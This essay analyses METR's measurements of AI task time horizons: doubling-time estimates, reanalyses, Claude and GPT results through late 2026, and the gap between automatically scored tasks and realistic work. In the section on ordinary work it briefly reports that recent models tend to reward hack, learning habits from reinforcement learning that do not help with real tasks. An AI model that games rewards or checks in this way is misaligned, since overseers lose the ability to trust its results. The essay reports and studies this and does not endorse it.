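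In November 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, up from 94 for o3 seven months earlier. That is about four fifths of a doubling, which implies a doubling time of about nine months. A month later METR added Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.5 was just under five months, so adding one model changed the estimated pace from slower than the old trend to much faster.

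Fitting a line through many models makes the estimate less sensitive to the last one, but the result still depends on which models the line includes:

| Source | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 | 143 days |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days |
| Greenblatt | January to August 2025 | 135 days |
| METR, TH1.1 | since 2019 | 196 days |
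| METR, TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days |

METR's January 2026 figures can therefore support a doubling time of six, four or three months, depending on when the trend line starts. A line starting in 2023 gives four months. If horizons had grown at a constant rate since 2019, starting the line later would make the estimates noisier but wouldn't consistently raise or lower them. The estimated doubling time instead gets shorter with each later start, as it would if growth had accelerated.

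The new task suite may account for some of the steepness. METR acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks and that the revision slightly changed what the suite measures. The revision raised o3's horizon by 29% but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by only 7%. Raising stronger models' horizons by more makes the trend line steeper even if the models are the same.

Two reanalyses from late 2026 support the trend more than the individual scores. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, whereas *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries the uncertainty in those times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or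 lower them by a factor of 2.3.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy ones. This would understate the best models' horizons the most, so true growth would be faster than METR estimated.

Nguyen and Fithian, the Berkeley statisticians, do not dispute the exponential growth. They calculated an ability score for each model without the final conversion into human time, and the rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, so the conversion does not cause the steady climb. Their corrections matter most for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the corrected horizons fall outside METR's confidence intervals. These models are at the lower end of a trend line that starts in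 2023, so errors in their horizons can change its slope.

An acceleration would be more convincing if it also appeared outside METR's tasks. In July 2025 METR compared nine benchmarks from different domains and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons varied widely. The method did not work for video understanding, where, as Nguyen and Fithian note, METR found little correlation between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds.

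Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures of AI capability. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by reinforcement learning. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the results suggest that the acceleration was real but concentrated in work that is easy to score.

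### Did the faster growth last?

In April 2025 a METR staff member forecast that if horizons kept doubling every 3.5 months, they would reach 16 hours in another 12 months, too long for METR's HCAST tasks to measure. Going from 1.5 to 16 hours takes 3.4 doublings, which is 12 months at 3.5 months each and 24 months at seven months each. Horizons would therefore reach 16 hours in April 2026 at the faster rate and April 2027 at the slower one, a large enough difference to test the forecast with later models.

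In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. The forecast was right to within about a month, and it was also right about the measurement problem. When METR added Mythos to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The strength of this evidence depends on how well METR could measure such a strong model. Claude Opus 4.6, released about a month before the Mythos test, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that the human completion times for many of those are guesses, and that the best models now solve most of them. An increase from o3's 121 minutes on the same suite to 12 hours implies a doubling time of 3.8 months. The bottom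 of the interval implies seven months and the top implies two. This calculation is rough because it treats o3's horizon as exact, but it shows that Opus 4.6's score alone cannot rule out the old rate.

The results on individual tasks are somewhat clearer. The suite Cotra describes had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. At the old rate, the best horizon in early 2026 would have been about six hours, and a model at that level should have struggled more with these tasks.

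METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also writes that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the headline figure in March 2025 was seven months.

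A horizon of a working week is about twice what the long-run trend predicted. In January, Cotra calculated that this trend, continued from Opus 4.5, would give a little less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Her own median forecast was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In March, after seeing Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. The November result is close to the top of her January range but well below her March guess.

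A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, had found the same pace in the TH1.1 data and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a low base, and could not sustain that rate once this spending made up a sizable fraction of their computing costs. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

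Progress may have sped up again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR study of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. The study used an index that combines many benchmarks, so its result does not convert directly into a doubling time for horizons. But it makes a return to seven months look unlikely in the near term, because AI's contribution to research would grow as models improve.

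It is also unclear whether equal steps on METR's chart mean equal progress on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty for AI may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond the range of the old suite. Cotra points out that people can seldom split a one-hour debugging job between them but can usually divide a month-long project into parts. If a long task is mostly a collection of shorter ones, a model that can do the parts and keep track of them could jump from a horizon of weeks to one of months without becoming much more capable.

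### Does it carry over to ordinary work?

The METR staff member who made the 16-hour forecast guessed that time horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, which companies can use for reinforcement learning, but only every seven months on more realistic ones. The guess for well-defined tasks has held up well.

The staff member gave three reasons for the split. First, in daily use, the gap between models' ability on well-defined tasks and their usefulness on METR's own code was growing. Second, progress in most other domains was slower than a four-month doubling. Third, recent models' tendency to reward hack suggested that they were learning some habits from reinforcement learning that do not help with realistic work. The staff member expected the pattern to end eventually, perhaps when reinforcement learning reached diminishing returns or when companies learned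 to apply it to realistic tasks.

There is strong evidence that models do worse on realistic work. METR found that their performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

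Time horizons on real work could be shorter and still grow just as fast. If they were always 33 times shorter but doubled every 3.6 months, they would be about 18 months behind. If they doubled every seven months instead, the gap would grow about ninefold every two years. Kwa and colleagues' comparison of messy and tidy tasks favoured a constant gap, since models improved at similar rates on both. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison could not show whether the gap is also constant for work that can't be scored that way.

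In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is growing. He compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with projected METR horizons at an 80% success rate. The projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly than the projections.

This is the most direct evidence for the staff member's guess about realistic tasks, but it covers only four months at one company. METR's figures in the comparison are also estimates converted from a general capability index, not measured horizons. Some of the gap could also come from whose time is used to measure the tasks. METR's contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues, so a company that measures tasks by the time its own experienced staff need would get much shorter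 horizons for the same model.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

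These grades show that models are getting better at judgment, but the grades have no time scale, so they cannot show whether the doubling time is four months, seven months or something else. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.
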